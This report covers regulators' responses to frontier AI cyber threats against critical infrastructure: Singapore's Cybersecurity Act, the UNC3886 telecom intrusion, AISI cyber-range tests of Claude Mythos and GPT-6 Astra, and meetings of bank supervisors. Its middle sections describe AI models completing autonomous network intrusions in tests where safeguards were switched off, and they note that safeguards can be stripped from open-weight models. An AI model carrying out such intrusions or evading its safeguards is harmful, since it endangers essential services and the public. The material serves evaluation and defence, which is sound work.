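# How regulators have responded to advanced AI threats to critical infrastructure: board reviews, industry meetings and sector testing

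## Critical information infrastructure and how it is regulated

Critical information infrastructure (CII) means the computer systems that the law designates for protection because their loss would disrupt an essential service, such as electricity, water, hospital care or banking. The organisation legally responsible for such a system, for example a power company or a bank, is its CII owner. Since April 2026, regulators of these systems have had to respond to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, because some of these models can find software flaws and work out how to exploit them. National cyber agencies and financial regulators have asked boards to review their defences, called firms to meetings, tested AI tools for defence and begun to turn requests into rules. Singapore is the fullest example, and its law shows what a regulator could already demand before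 the new models arrived.

### What counts as critical

Under Singapore Statutes Online's *Cybersecurity Act 2018* (2018), a computer system meets the legal test for critical information infrastructure if it is necessary for the continuous delivery of an essential service and its loss or compromise would have "a debilitating effect" on the availability of that service in Singapore. A schedule to the Act lists 46 essential services in 11 sectors: energy, info-communications, water, healthcare, banking and finance, security and emergency services, aviation, land transport, maritime, government, and media. Some are less obvious than power and water, such as airport baggage handling, stormwater management, fuel supply for ships and newspaper publishing.

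Designation applies to a system, not a company. A power company's grid control system may be CII while its payroll and staff email are not, although an intruder may well get in through the email. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore acknowledged this limit in *CSA's Initiatives to Strengthen Singapore's Cyber Defences Amid an AI-Driven Threat Landscape* (2026). The agency now requires every CII owner to obtain the Cyber Trust mark, a certificate of good security practice across the wider organisation, by the end of 2027. A designation lasts five years unless the authorities withdraw or extend it. They do not have to publish it, so outsiders cannot check which systems the law covers.

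Britain and the United States use broader terms than Singapore. Britain's term is critical national infrastructure, which the Cabinet Office definition in Designing Buildings' *Critical National Infrastructure* says covers facilities, sites, people and processes as well as networks and information. The American term, critical infrastructure, also includes physical assets. A British reservoir or an American dam can therefore be critical infrastructure itself, whereas in Singapore only the computers that run it could be CII. All three countries divide the work by sector. *NIPP 2013* (2013), an American national plan for protecting infrastructure, pairs each sector with a federal agency, and Britain gives each sector a lead government department.

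The British label also has less legal force than a Singaporean designation. The Record's *UK designates the data center sector part of its 'Critical National Infrastructure'* reported that industry representatives saw the British government's addition of data centres to the list in 2024 as mainly a statement of intent. Binding duties have to come from other legislation, such as the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was still being amended on 19 October 2026, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

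### Flaws, patches and the time in between

Suppose a water company's engineers log in from home through a gateway, a device at the edge of the network that checks passwords. A mistake in the gateway's software makes it skip the password check when a user name is very long. This mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. An attacker who notices it writes a short program, called an exploit, that sends a very long user name and gets in.

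The flaw is a zero-day as long as the gateway's maker does not know of it or has not repaired it. The company can do little about it directly because there is nothing to install. Suppose the maker learns of the flaw on the 1st of the month and releases a patch, a software update that removes it, on the 10th, and the company installs the patch on the 24th. The exposure window, the time during which attackers can exploit the flaw in the unpatched gateway, runs from the day an attacker could first use the flaw until the 24th. The company controls only the last fourteen days. Those days may also be the most dangerous, since anyone can compare the old software with the new and see what the maker changed.

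Regulators' worry about AI is largely about those fourteen days. Tan (2026), a senior minister of state in Singapore's digital ministry, warned in *Opening Address by SMS Tan Kiat How at STACK x Cybersecurity Conference* that the time organisations have to patch "may shrink from days to minutes". This was a forecast, and Tan gave no measurements. But an organisation that needs two weeks to install a patch would be exposed to attack long before the time available shrank to minutes.

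Some organisations need far more than two weeks, often for good reasons. An office laptop is information technology (IT), which handles documents, messages and records. It can download a patch overnight and restart in the morning, and if the patch is faulty, one employee loses a few hours' work. Operational technology (OT) consists of computers that control physical equipment, such as the pumps and valves of a water plant. The Cybersecurity Act covers both IT and OT, and its examples of OT include the programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that might start a pump or open a valve.

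A controller that doses chlorine at a water treatment plant runs day and night. To patch it, engineers may have to restart it, which means stopping treatment or running it by hand. A faulty patch could interrupt the supply or spoil the water, so engineers first ask the manufacturer whether the update is safe for that exact configuration, test it on spare equipment, and then wait for a planned shutdown that may be months away. Some controllers are so old that the manufacturer no longer issues patches. Until a patch is installed, or if none exists, the plant can cut the controller off from the office network, restrict who may connect to it and monitor its traffic. If a weakness remains, management may record a decision to tolerate it, which security staff call risk acceptance.

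Old and unusual systems used to be safer because few attackers knew how to break into them. Tan argued that AI erodes this protection too, by speeding up the search for flaws in obscure code and industrial equipment. If Tan is right, the systems with the longest exposure windows are also losing the obscurity that made those windows tolerable.

### Who does what under the Cybersecurity Act

The Commissioner of Cybersecurity, David Koh, administers the Act. He is also chief executive of the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA), which is the Commissioner's office. The Commissioner monitors threats, responds to serious incidents, decides which systems are CII, writes codes of practice for their owners and enforces the law against them. Other countries often split up these roles.

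One agency can't be expected to understand both air traffic control and bank settlement, so the Act involves sector leads, CSA's term for the government bodies that oversee individual sectors. The minister can appoint an official from the body that supervises an industry as an Assistant Commissioner for that industry's systems. According to the text on Singapore Statutes Online, the Commissioner can delegate many powers to this official, including the power to give owners binding directions, but only the Commissioner can designate a system as CII.

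Owners of critical information infrastructure must provide information on the design and security of their systems on request, and report material changes within 30 days. They must conduct a risk assessment at least once a year and commission an audit at least once every two years, from an auditor whom the Commissioner has approved or appointed. They must join national exercises when the Commissioner directs them to. An owner who fails to carry out the audit or the risk assessment can face a fine of up to S$100,000, two years in prison, or both, and a further S$5,000 for each day the offence continues after conviction.

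Amendments in force since 31 October 2025 tightened the rules for reporting attacks. According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Provisions in the Cybersecurity (Amendment) Act to Come Into Force* (2025), owners now have two hours to tell CSA about an incident they suspect is the work of an advanced persistent threat (APT), a skilled and often state-backed attacker who tries to stay inside a network for a long time. Fuller details are due within 72 hours and a final report within 30 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity (Critical Information Infrastructure) (Amendment) Regulations entered into force*. The amendments also cover virtual computers, systems abroad, and systems that a service provider relies on but does not own. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) noted in November that other amendments were not yet in force, including a revised penalty regime and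 the rules for providers of foundational digital infrastructure, the services on which other digital services depend.

The Act's sections on owners' duties set no deadline for installing a patch, and the regular checks take place every one or two years, which is slow when the exposure window is a matter of days. In June 2026 Koh called for a cycle that is "continuous, rather than point-in-time checks". If a company commits an offence under the Act, a director who ought reasonably to have known of it and failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it is also guilty. Directors therefore had a personal stake in cybersecurity before any regulator wrote to boards about AI.

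### From advice to orders

Regulators have several ways of getting an owner to act, and these differ in legal force, though press coverage tends to describe them all as a "call" or a "warning". The table ranks five of these methods from weakest to strongest, as they work for CII owners in Singapore.

| Instrument | Who receives it | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Anyone who reads it | Nothing; it recommends measures |
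| Letter | Particular organisations, or all CII owners | Nothing by itself, but it puts the request on record |
| Convened meeting | The executives whom the regulator calls in | Nothing by itself, but the regulator can question firms directly |
| Code of practice | Every owner to whom it applies | Compliance, unless the Commissioner grants a waiver |
| Direction | One owner or a class of owners | Specific action by a deadline, on pain of prosecution |

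The first three are ordered more by the pressure they put on firms than by their legal force. A bank breaks no rule by ignoring an advisory, or by ignoring a letter unless the letter invokes a formal power, such as the power to demand information. But few firms will want to explain to their supervisor, in a room with their competitors, why they have done nothing. A letter may also make it harder for a director to argue later that the board could not have known of a danger.

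Under the Act, a code of practice "has no legislative effect", but everyone to whom it applies must comply with it. The Commissioner can therefore change the technical rules by publishing a notice, without going back to Parliament. The part of the Act on owners does not make breaching a code an offence in itself, but the Commissioner can order an audit at the owner's expense or direct the owner to comply with the code. Disobeying that direction is an offence.

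A direction must state a deadline. The Commissioner normally has to announce it beforehand and consider objections, but can skip this where it is impracticable or undesirable. The owner may appeal to the minister, but must generally obey the direction while the appeal is pending. The minister also has emergency powers. If an essential service faces a serious and imminent threat, the minister can order any person or organisation to take measures against the threat, and anyone who refuses can be imprisoned for up to ten years.

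### UNC3886 and Operation CYBER GUARDIAN

The intrusion by the group UNC3886 into Singapore's four main telecom operators, Singtel, StarHub, M1 and Simba, shows most clearly how this system worked under strain before the AI models of April 2026. The government's response began in March 2025, according to The Star's *Singapore mounts largest cybersecurity op against UNC3886, more than 100 cyberdefenders activated* (2026). K Shanmugam, the coordinating minister for national security, first told the public on 18 July 2025 that the group was attacking critical infrastructure. Details followed only in February 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Singapore Takes Down Chinese Hackers Targeting Telco Networks* links the group to China, but CSA's own statement does not name a state.

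That statement, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Largest Multi-Agency Cyber Operation Mounted to Counter Threat* (2026), describes two of the group's methods. In one instance, the attackers used a zero-day exploit to get past a firewall at the edge of an operator's network and took a small amount of technical data, probably to learn how the network was laid out. Prompt patching would not have stopped them, because no patch existed. In another, they installed rootkits, which are programs that hide themselves and preserve the attackers' access, so the defenders had to search whole networks for them.

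The operators detected the activity themselves and alerted CSA and the telecom regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, months before the two-hour reporting rule took effect. The authorities then launched Operation CYBER GUARDIAN, which lasted more than eleven months and involved more than 100 defenders from six government agencies, including the armed forces' digital service and the Internal Security Department. They worked with the operators to limit the group's movement, closed its access points and expanded monitoring. According to *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo* (Teo, 2026), the response followed a classified 2020 plan that sets out the roles of government and companies in an attack and that the agencies had rehearsed but never before used in a real operation.

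From what is public, the damage was limited. In one instance the attackers reached a few critical systems but did not get far enough to disrupt services, and investigators found no evidence that they took customer records. Teo, the minister in charge of cybersecurity, still considered the threat potentially more serious than the 2018 theft of over 1.5 million records from the health group SingHealth, because the attackers might one day have been able to cut off phone or internet services.

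The account warrants some caution because it comes almost entirely from the government, and a lack of evidence is less reassuring than usual when the intruder specialises in hiding its tracks. The official wording has also softened. In February CSA wrote that the group had gained access to parts of the networks, but by June it was calling the episode an "attempted cyber intrusion". The published facts do show that one group in one sector occupied more than 100 specialists for most of a year, and Teo warned that power, water and transport could be next.

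On 21 October, while the operation was still under way, Shanmugam (2025), in *Singapore International Cyber Week*, announced that the government would share classified threat intelligence with infrastructure owners. Until then, only the government had access to such material. The Star's *Singapore gov't to share classified threat intelligence with critical sectors* lists energy, telecommunications and finance among the sectors concerned. Shanmugam reasoned that most owners are private companies whose main job is to deliver water, power or transport, and that regulation alone would not equip them to face state-backed attackers. The government would also explore working with certain owners to search for intruders and simulate attacks, again using classified material.

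By April 2026, Tan was describing the sharing as selective and saying that the government would also equip owners with proprietary detection systems. Neither minister said how many owners receive the intelligence or whether it has helped anyone find an intruder. Such intelligence is most useful against attackers the government already watches, and less useful against a new attacker exploiting a newly discovered flaw. Shanmugam told the conference that some attacks would succeed and that the country had to be prepared for some operations to run in a degraded state for a time.

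## April 2026: what the new AI models could do in cyber tests

On 7 April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that it gave only to selected partners. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical account, called the model "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Anthropic said that within a few weeks it had used the model to find thousands of zero-days, many of them critical, in every major operating system and every major web browser. If so, flaws like the one that got UNC3886 past a Singaporean telecom operator's firewall would become much easier to find.

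Outsiders could check little of this at first. According to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*, Anthropic withheld the technical details because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched. Regulators therefore had to rely on Anthropic's own claims and whatever independent tests they could find. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2026), told Parliament on 5 May that the government had no access to Mythos and was judging the risk from published evaluations, threat intelligence and its contacts with AI companies. The most detailed early evaluation came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested the cyber skills of AI models since 2023.

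### The 32-step intrusion

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test that AISI gave Mythos. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a prepared system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. But each challenge tests one skill in isolation, while a real intrusion requires dozens of steps across many machines.

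To test the whole sequence, AISI built a cyber range, a simulated network where people or models can practise attacks safely. The range, called The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four segments. The attacker's aim is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database, which takes 32 steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups these steps into nine milestones. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. The model starts with access to the network and standard security-testing tools, and works without human help.

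Mythos made ten attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens, the fragments of words in which a language model reads and writes. It completed all 32 steps in three attempts, which no model had done before, and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos was still making progress as it approached the token limit, so AISI expected better results with a higher one. A 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 cost only roughly $85.

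The test network had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm elsewhere. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

OpenAI rated its GPT-5.5, also from April, "High" for cyber capability on its own risk scale, one level below "Critical". The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish AISI's simulated intrusion, again with no active defences in place. It finished in three of ten attempts. AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in six of ten, so the figures regulators had first read were out of date within weeks, without the release of a new model.

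### What a range can show about a power grid or a bank

Tests on a cyber range can show that a model can carry out a long intrusion without expert guidance. They also allow a fair comparison between models, since all of them face the same network. They do not measure how likely attackers are to break into a particular power company or bank, because that depends on defences and people that the simulation leaves out.

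An attacker using a model that succeeds three times in ten can try again after a failure. If the attempts are independent and failure has no consequences, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁵). On a monitored network, however, one clumsy attempt may alert the defenders and spoil the rest. UNC3886 went to great lengths to stay hidden in Singapore's telecom networks, but The Last Ones did not test whether a model can avoid detection.

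AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, covered operational technology, which power grids depend on heavily. The first version of Mythos failed to complete it, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure showed almost nothing about its skill with industrial equipment. The newer version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, the first time any model had done so. This result still falls well short of showing that a model could black out a city, because a real grid has control-room staff who may notice that something is wrong and equipment that engineers can often operate by hand.

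A large bank differs from The Last Ones mainly in having people who watch its network and can disconnect a machine that behaves strangely. The April result applies more directly to smaller organisations whose networks resemble the simulated one, such as a clinic or a maintenance contractor. Some of these organisations supply or connect to critical systems without being CII owners.

Some differences between a range and real life make the models look stronger than they are, but others make them look weaker. AISI used a fairly simple set-up and a fixed token budget, and nobody stepped in when a model got stuck. A criminal group could use more tokens and have a skilled person guide the model through the hard parts.

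### How fast the capability is growing

Officials and business groups soon also began to quote a rate of progress. techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, reported in *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) that AISI had found frontier models' capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months before. AISI later published slightly different figures, which describe something narrower.

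AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the length of the self-contained hacking tasks that models can complete, based on how long each task would take a human expert. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then used each model's success rates to calculate its time horizon, the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

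AISI fitted an exponential curve to the time horizons of the best models. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, which amounts to about 2.8-fold growth in a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold growth in a year.

Mythos and GPT-5.5 were then well above both trends, but AISI could not say how far above. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take twelve. Mythos solved all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the budget on the range. Without that limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. It was also unclear whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

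The earlier trend seems fairly solid. Leaving out any single model keeps the pre-Mythos estimate of the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and the research organisation METR's results for software engineering imply a similar figure of 4.2 months. The trend is weaker evidence about real attacks. A model that can handle tasks twice as long cannot necessarily break into twice as many banks, and AISI said its data did not show how these skills would carry over to defended systems.

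### Step change or continuum

Regulators interpreted the April results differently. On 8 May, Australia's markets regulator, ASIC (2026), called frontier models "a step-change in capability" in a letter to the financial firms it licenses. On 5 May, MDDI had told Singapore's Parliament that the advances were "part of a continuum rather than a step change". The ministry argued that GPT-5.5 already had comparable skills and was more widely available, and that open-source models would probably catch up within months.

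ASIC and MDDI were closer than these phrases suggest. ASIC added that the models did not create entirely new categories of risk, and MDDI described AI as amplifying a systemic risk that already existed. Both told organisations to patch faster and get basic security right. The difference matters for how much safety to expect from restricting access to one model. Keeping Mythos from attackers would give defenders a good deal of time if it was far ahead of rival models, but much less if they were close behind.

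Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by an AI research organisation, distinguishes between discovering a flaw and developing an exploit for it, two abilities that the debate tended to conflate. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, into a single index. On this index, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five months).

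These figures favour ASIC's description, at least for exploits. They also suggest why MDDI could reasonably have thought the two models comparable. Some early comparisons used a weaker, internal version of Mythos, which was very close to GPT-5.5. On other benchmarks both models scored near the maximum, which hid the gap between them.

The evidence of a leap in finding flaws is weaker. Epoch AI found that the serious vulnerabilities publicly recorded by 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on running them. Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl, widely used and heavily audited software that other AI tools had reportedly already scanned. Curl's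 lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos found more than those tools had.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was more impressed. It rated Mythos as highly as elite security researchers, although the model found no new classes of flaw. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's advantage in discovery probably lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws were serious. This helps companies that have thousands of reports and few people to check them.

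AISI's own range results could suggest either a leap or steady progress, depending on the measure. Complete intrusions rose from none with Opus 4.6 to three in ten with the first version of Mythos, while the average number of steps rose from 16 to 22. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI took GPT-5.5's results as a sign that the gains were not confined to one family of models. The Decoder reported that AISI increasingly saw cyber skill as a by-product of general improvements in areas such as programming and autonomy. If so, any company that builds a better general model may also make it better at hacking, even unintentionally.

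MDDI's forecast about open-source models is harder to settle. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* examined models whose parameters anyone can download and modify. It estimated that the best of them trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Once such a model is public, its developer cannot withdraw it or monitor its use, and users can remove its safeguards. It may also be cheap to run. AISI estimated that a full-length range run cost $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

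With a lag of four to seven months, a downloadable model would have reached the level of April's Mythos between August and November 2026. AISI warned against assuming this, because open models had so far matched only those released before the April jump. Even so, MDDI was right that other models would soon match Mythos, which was the most important point for policy.

### The defeat of AISI's hardest range

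By August, OpenAI had said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" capability, the level above GPT-5.5's rating, in a forthcoming model called Astra. The security company Irregular then tested the model, now named GPT-6 Astra, on 226 challenges that use real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

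AISI had meanwhile been building harder ranges, because undefended networks could no longer distinguish between the best models. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure. The American security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design. The network had encrypted or signed internal traffic, separate workstations for administrators and automated protection on its machines. Unlike in The Last Ones, the designers had not planted a route for an attacker to find.

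AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that both models took control of the part of the network AISI had set as the target in every run they completed.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

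The five hours in the headline of Constantin's article refer to a single run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". Its staff were also struck that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both models had reached the "Critical" level.

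Zero Energy answers part of the question that AISI left open in April by showing that a hardened network with sensible settings and automated protection did not stop these models. It does not settle whether a team of defenders would have stopped them, because the range had no security staff, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. On a monitored network, defenders would have had fifteen hours to notice the intruder, which is a long time.

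Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists further caveats from AISI's technical report:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so the results do not reflect what an ordinary customer could do with them.
- One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The machines lacked patches issued from September 2026 onwards.
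- A misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.
- The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or old equipment.

The last of these could mean that essential services are either harder or easier to attack than Zero Energy. Cloud providers may add defences that Zero Energy lacked, but a hospital or water company with thousands of users and decades-old machines has many more possible weaknesses. The router mistake makes AISI's measurement less reliable because it made the test easier than planned. But real networks contain similar mistakes, and this one got into a network that specialists had spent months securing.

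The NCSC titled its response *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), adopting the term that Singapore's government had rejected in May. The post itself used the slightly milder phrase "a significant step up in cyber capability", as quoted in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

The attacks the NCSC was seeing were less sophisticated. A week earlier, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the agency had seen AI-assisted attacks rise markedly since September. The agency attributed the rise largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. AI made attackers faster and more persistent, but the agency said they were not exploiting any new weaknesses.

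## April to July 2026: financial authorities call in the banks

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the heads of several large American banks went to the Treasury building in Washington to hear a warning about it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell had called them in at short notice. By the end of May, authorities in Canada, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the euro area had called in banks too. The meetings were private and imposed no legal duties, so it is hard to judge how much they achieved.

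### The Treasury meeting

The fullest account, Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), relies mostly on anonymous sources. The sources said Bessent and Powell had summoned chief executives including Jane Fraser of Citigroup, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley, Brian Moynihan of Bank of America, Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo and David Solomon of Goldman Sachs. Regulators class all the invited banks as systemically important, which means trouble at any one of them could spread through the financial system.

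Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, was unable to attend. His bank probably knew the most about Mythos, because it was already a partner in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations early access to the model so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

The meeting came together quickly partly because many of the executives happened to be in Washington already for a meeting of the Financial Services Forum, which lobbies for the largest banks. They were having dinner together early in the week when the call to the Treasury came, according to a CNBC report that OODA Loop summarised.

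Officials have confirmed only the outline of the meeting. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reported that Kevin Hassett, the White House's chief economic adviser, said on Fox News that Bessent and Powell "went through the cyber risks" with the bankers. A Treasury spokesperson said that Bessent had called the meeting to start a coordinated approach to rapid developments in AI, according to PYMNTS's *Feds Warn Major Banks of Anthropic Mythos Cyber Threat*. The department also told CBS News that it planned further meetings with regulators and institutions (*Fed Chair Jerome Powell, Treasury's Bessent and top bank CEOs met*). The Federal Reserve declined to comment.

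The anonymous accounts are the only source for what Bessent and Powell asked of the banks. According to these accounts, the two men wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. None mentions a specific demand, such as a deadline for installing patches or a date for reporting back.

Some of the unnamed sources told Bloomberg that Powell's presence showed the worry was about the whole financial system and had nothing to do with the Trump administration's quarrel with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk. This is the usual explanation, and it is plausible. The Federal Reserve examines banks, so a bank that ignored the warning could expect examiners to raise it again.

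Hassett said Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release of Mythos "until our officials have figured everything out", whereas Anthropic said it was restricting the model because of what it could do. Both may be true, since the company had been discussing Mythos with officials before the announcement. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) describes the meeting as "undoubtedly" a result of those discussions, but its account relies on press reports.

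More banks gained access to the model in the following days. Wall Street banks had started testing Mythos by 13 April, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026). Pick confirmed that Morgan Stanley was using a test version, and Dimon said the model revealed "a lot of vulnerabilities that need to be fixed". Nobody has shown that the meeting led to this access, and the banks had their own good reasons to want it.

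### Canada and Britain turn to standing groups

Canada's finance ministry and the Bank of Canada met bank executives on Friday 10 April, three days after the Americans met. A ministry spokesperson confirmed the meeting and said Anthropic's model was among the topics. The meeting took place in the central bank's existing financial sector resiliency group, according to CFJC Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos shows need to ‘come to grips’ with AI risks* (2026). A week later, Bank of Canada governor Tiff Macklem said financial systems needed to "come to grips" with such models (CFJC Today, 2026; BNN Bloomberg, 2026). The Canadians have published no list of actions from the meeting.

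Britain had a similar forum, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), which the Bank of England co-chairs with the trade body UK Finance. Its members include the chief executives of the country's eight largest banks, four providers of financial infrastructure and two insurers, according to The Next Web's *UK banks get their Mythos briefing within days*. The Treasury, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, also take part.

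On 14 April, Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, said that central banks and regulators had to work out quickly what Mythos meant for them, according to Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026). CMORG discussed the model at its next meeting, on 22 April. Afterwards its two chairs said that the financial industry "is prepared for these developments", according to James (2026). They encouraged firms to use AI in their defences, look for ways to automate their response to attacks and read new guidance from an international group through which financial firms share information on threats.

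This was more than the Americans or Canadians published, but Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) shows that the Bank of England and major institutions had judged themselves prepared. The chairs released no test results or figures on how long banks took to install patches. They also had a reason to sound calm, since a central bank that says banks are unprepared for an attack may alarm depositors and encourage attackers.

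Later British documents were less reassuring. On 15 May the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury warned in a joint statement that firms which had underinvested in basic security would probably become "progressively more exposed". The statement listed steps that firms should take but was not meant to introduce new expectations. According to A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026), guidance that CMORG published in early June said firms might have to cut the time they take to fix flaws from weeks to days, and sometimes hours. If fixes still took weeks in June, the industry can hardly have been ready in April to patch as fast as the new models required, though it may have been prepared in the sense of having plans and people in place.

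Still, the guidance is the most useful known result of these early meetings. CMORG published it, so firms outside the group could compare their own practices with it.

### The spring meetings and the question of access

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank held their spring meetings in Washington the week after the Treasury warning. Finance ministers and central bankers had expected to talk about the Middle East, private credit and government debt, but Mythos dominated their discussions, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*. Dan Katz, the IMF's deputy head, said the issue would be "absolutely essential" to the international agenda for months.

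Officials agreed less on what to do. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said that no governance framework existed for such models. Some officials called for a coordinated international response, but some regulators doubted that governments could manage one given the political tensions between them. Bailey said that rules were hard to time, because acting too early may miss the target or distort the technology, which may be out of control if regulators wait too long.

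Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial regulators from the major economies. At his request, Anthropic agreed to brief the board's members on weaknesses that Mythos had found in the financial system's defences, according to CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026). The agreement was a concrete gain, but it left regulators dependent on Anthropic for information about the danger of Anthropic's own product. The board later wrote its own letter on the risks.

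Many Europeans at the meetings had not been able to test the model. One bank executive said the matter was obviously serious if Anthropic's claims were true, but that it was too early to know. François-Louis Michaud, the new head of the European Banking Authority, an EU regulator, said his organisation was still considering how best to respond.

The ECB directly supervises the euro area's largest banks. Frank Elderson, vice-chair of its supervisory board, argued in *Market fragmentation is banks' real constraint* (2026), an interview published on 13 May, that lack of access "is not an excuse for inaction". He told banks to search for flaws with the AI tools they already had. He said they should also stop putting off fixes for minor flaws, because Mythos could quickly combine several into a serious attack.

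The security technologist Bruce Schneier called the Mythos announcement "very much a PR play" and said that a security company, Aisle, had reproduced some of Anthropic's discoveries with older, cheaper public models. If so, a bank without Mythos could find at least some of the same flaws, which lends some support to Elderson's advice. Schneier accepted that finding a flaw is different from turning it into a working attack.

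The ECB called its banks to a meeting on Tuesday 26 May, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. It supervises about 111 large banks, including the European subsidiaries of Wall Street groups such as JPMorgan. FStech's *ECB summons bank leaders to urgent meeting on AI-driven cybersecurity risks* reported that the ECB planned to encourage American lenders that had access to Mythos to tell the others what they had found. Banks using the model had already uncovered scores of vulnerabilities. Elderson also warned that an attacker might now need only about 30 minutes to work out from a patch the flaw it repairs. These reports describe the ECB's plans for the meeting, and it is not public whether the American banks agreed to share anything.

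### Japan and Hong Kong

Japan's approach was broader from the start. On 24 April its Financial Services Agency brought together the governor of the Bank of Japan, the National Cybersecurity Office, the stock exchange, and the heads and chief cybersecurity officers of the three largest banks. Satsuki Katayama, the finance minister, said the same day that the banks had described limits to what each could find out about the threat alone and had welcomed a forum with the government (Financial Services Agency, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance*, 2026).

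Katayama proposed a working group, which she called a Japanese version of Project Glasswing for finance, and the participants agreed to set it up. She wanted it to include technology companies because they would have to distribute the patches. When a journalist asked how the government would protect small regional banks, whose systems may be weaker, Katayama replied that the agency supervised them all and must not allow a loss of confidence, but she did not mention any specific help.

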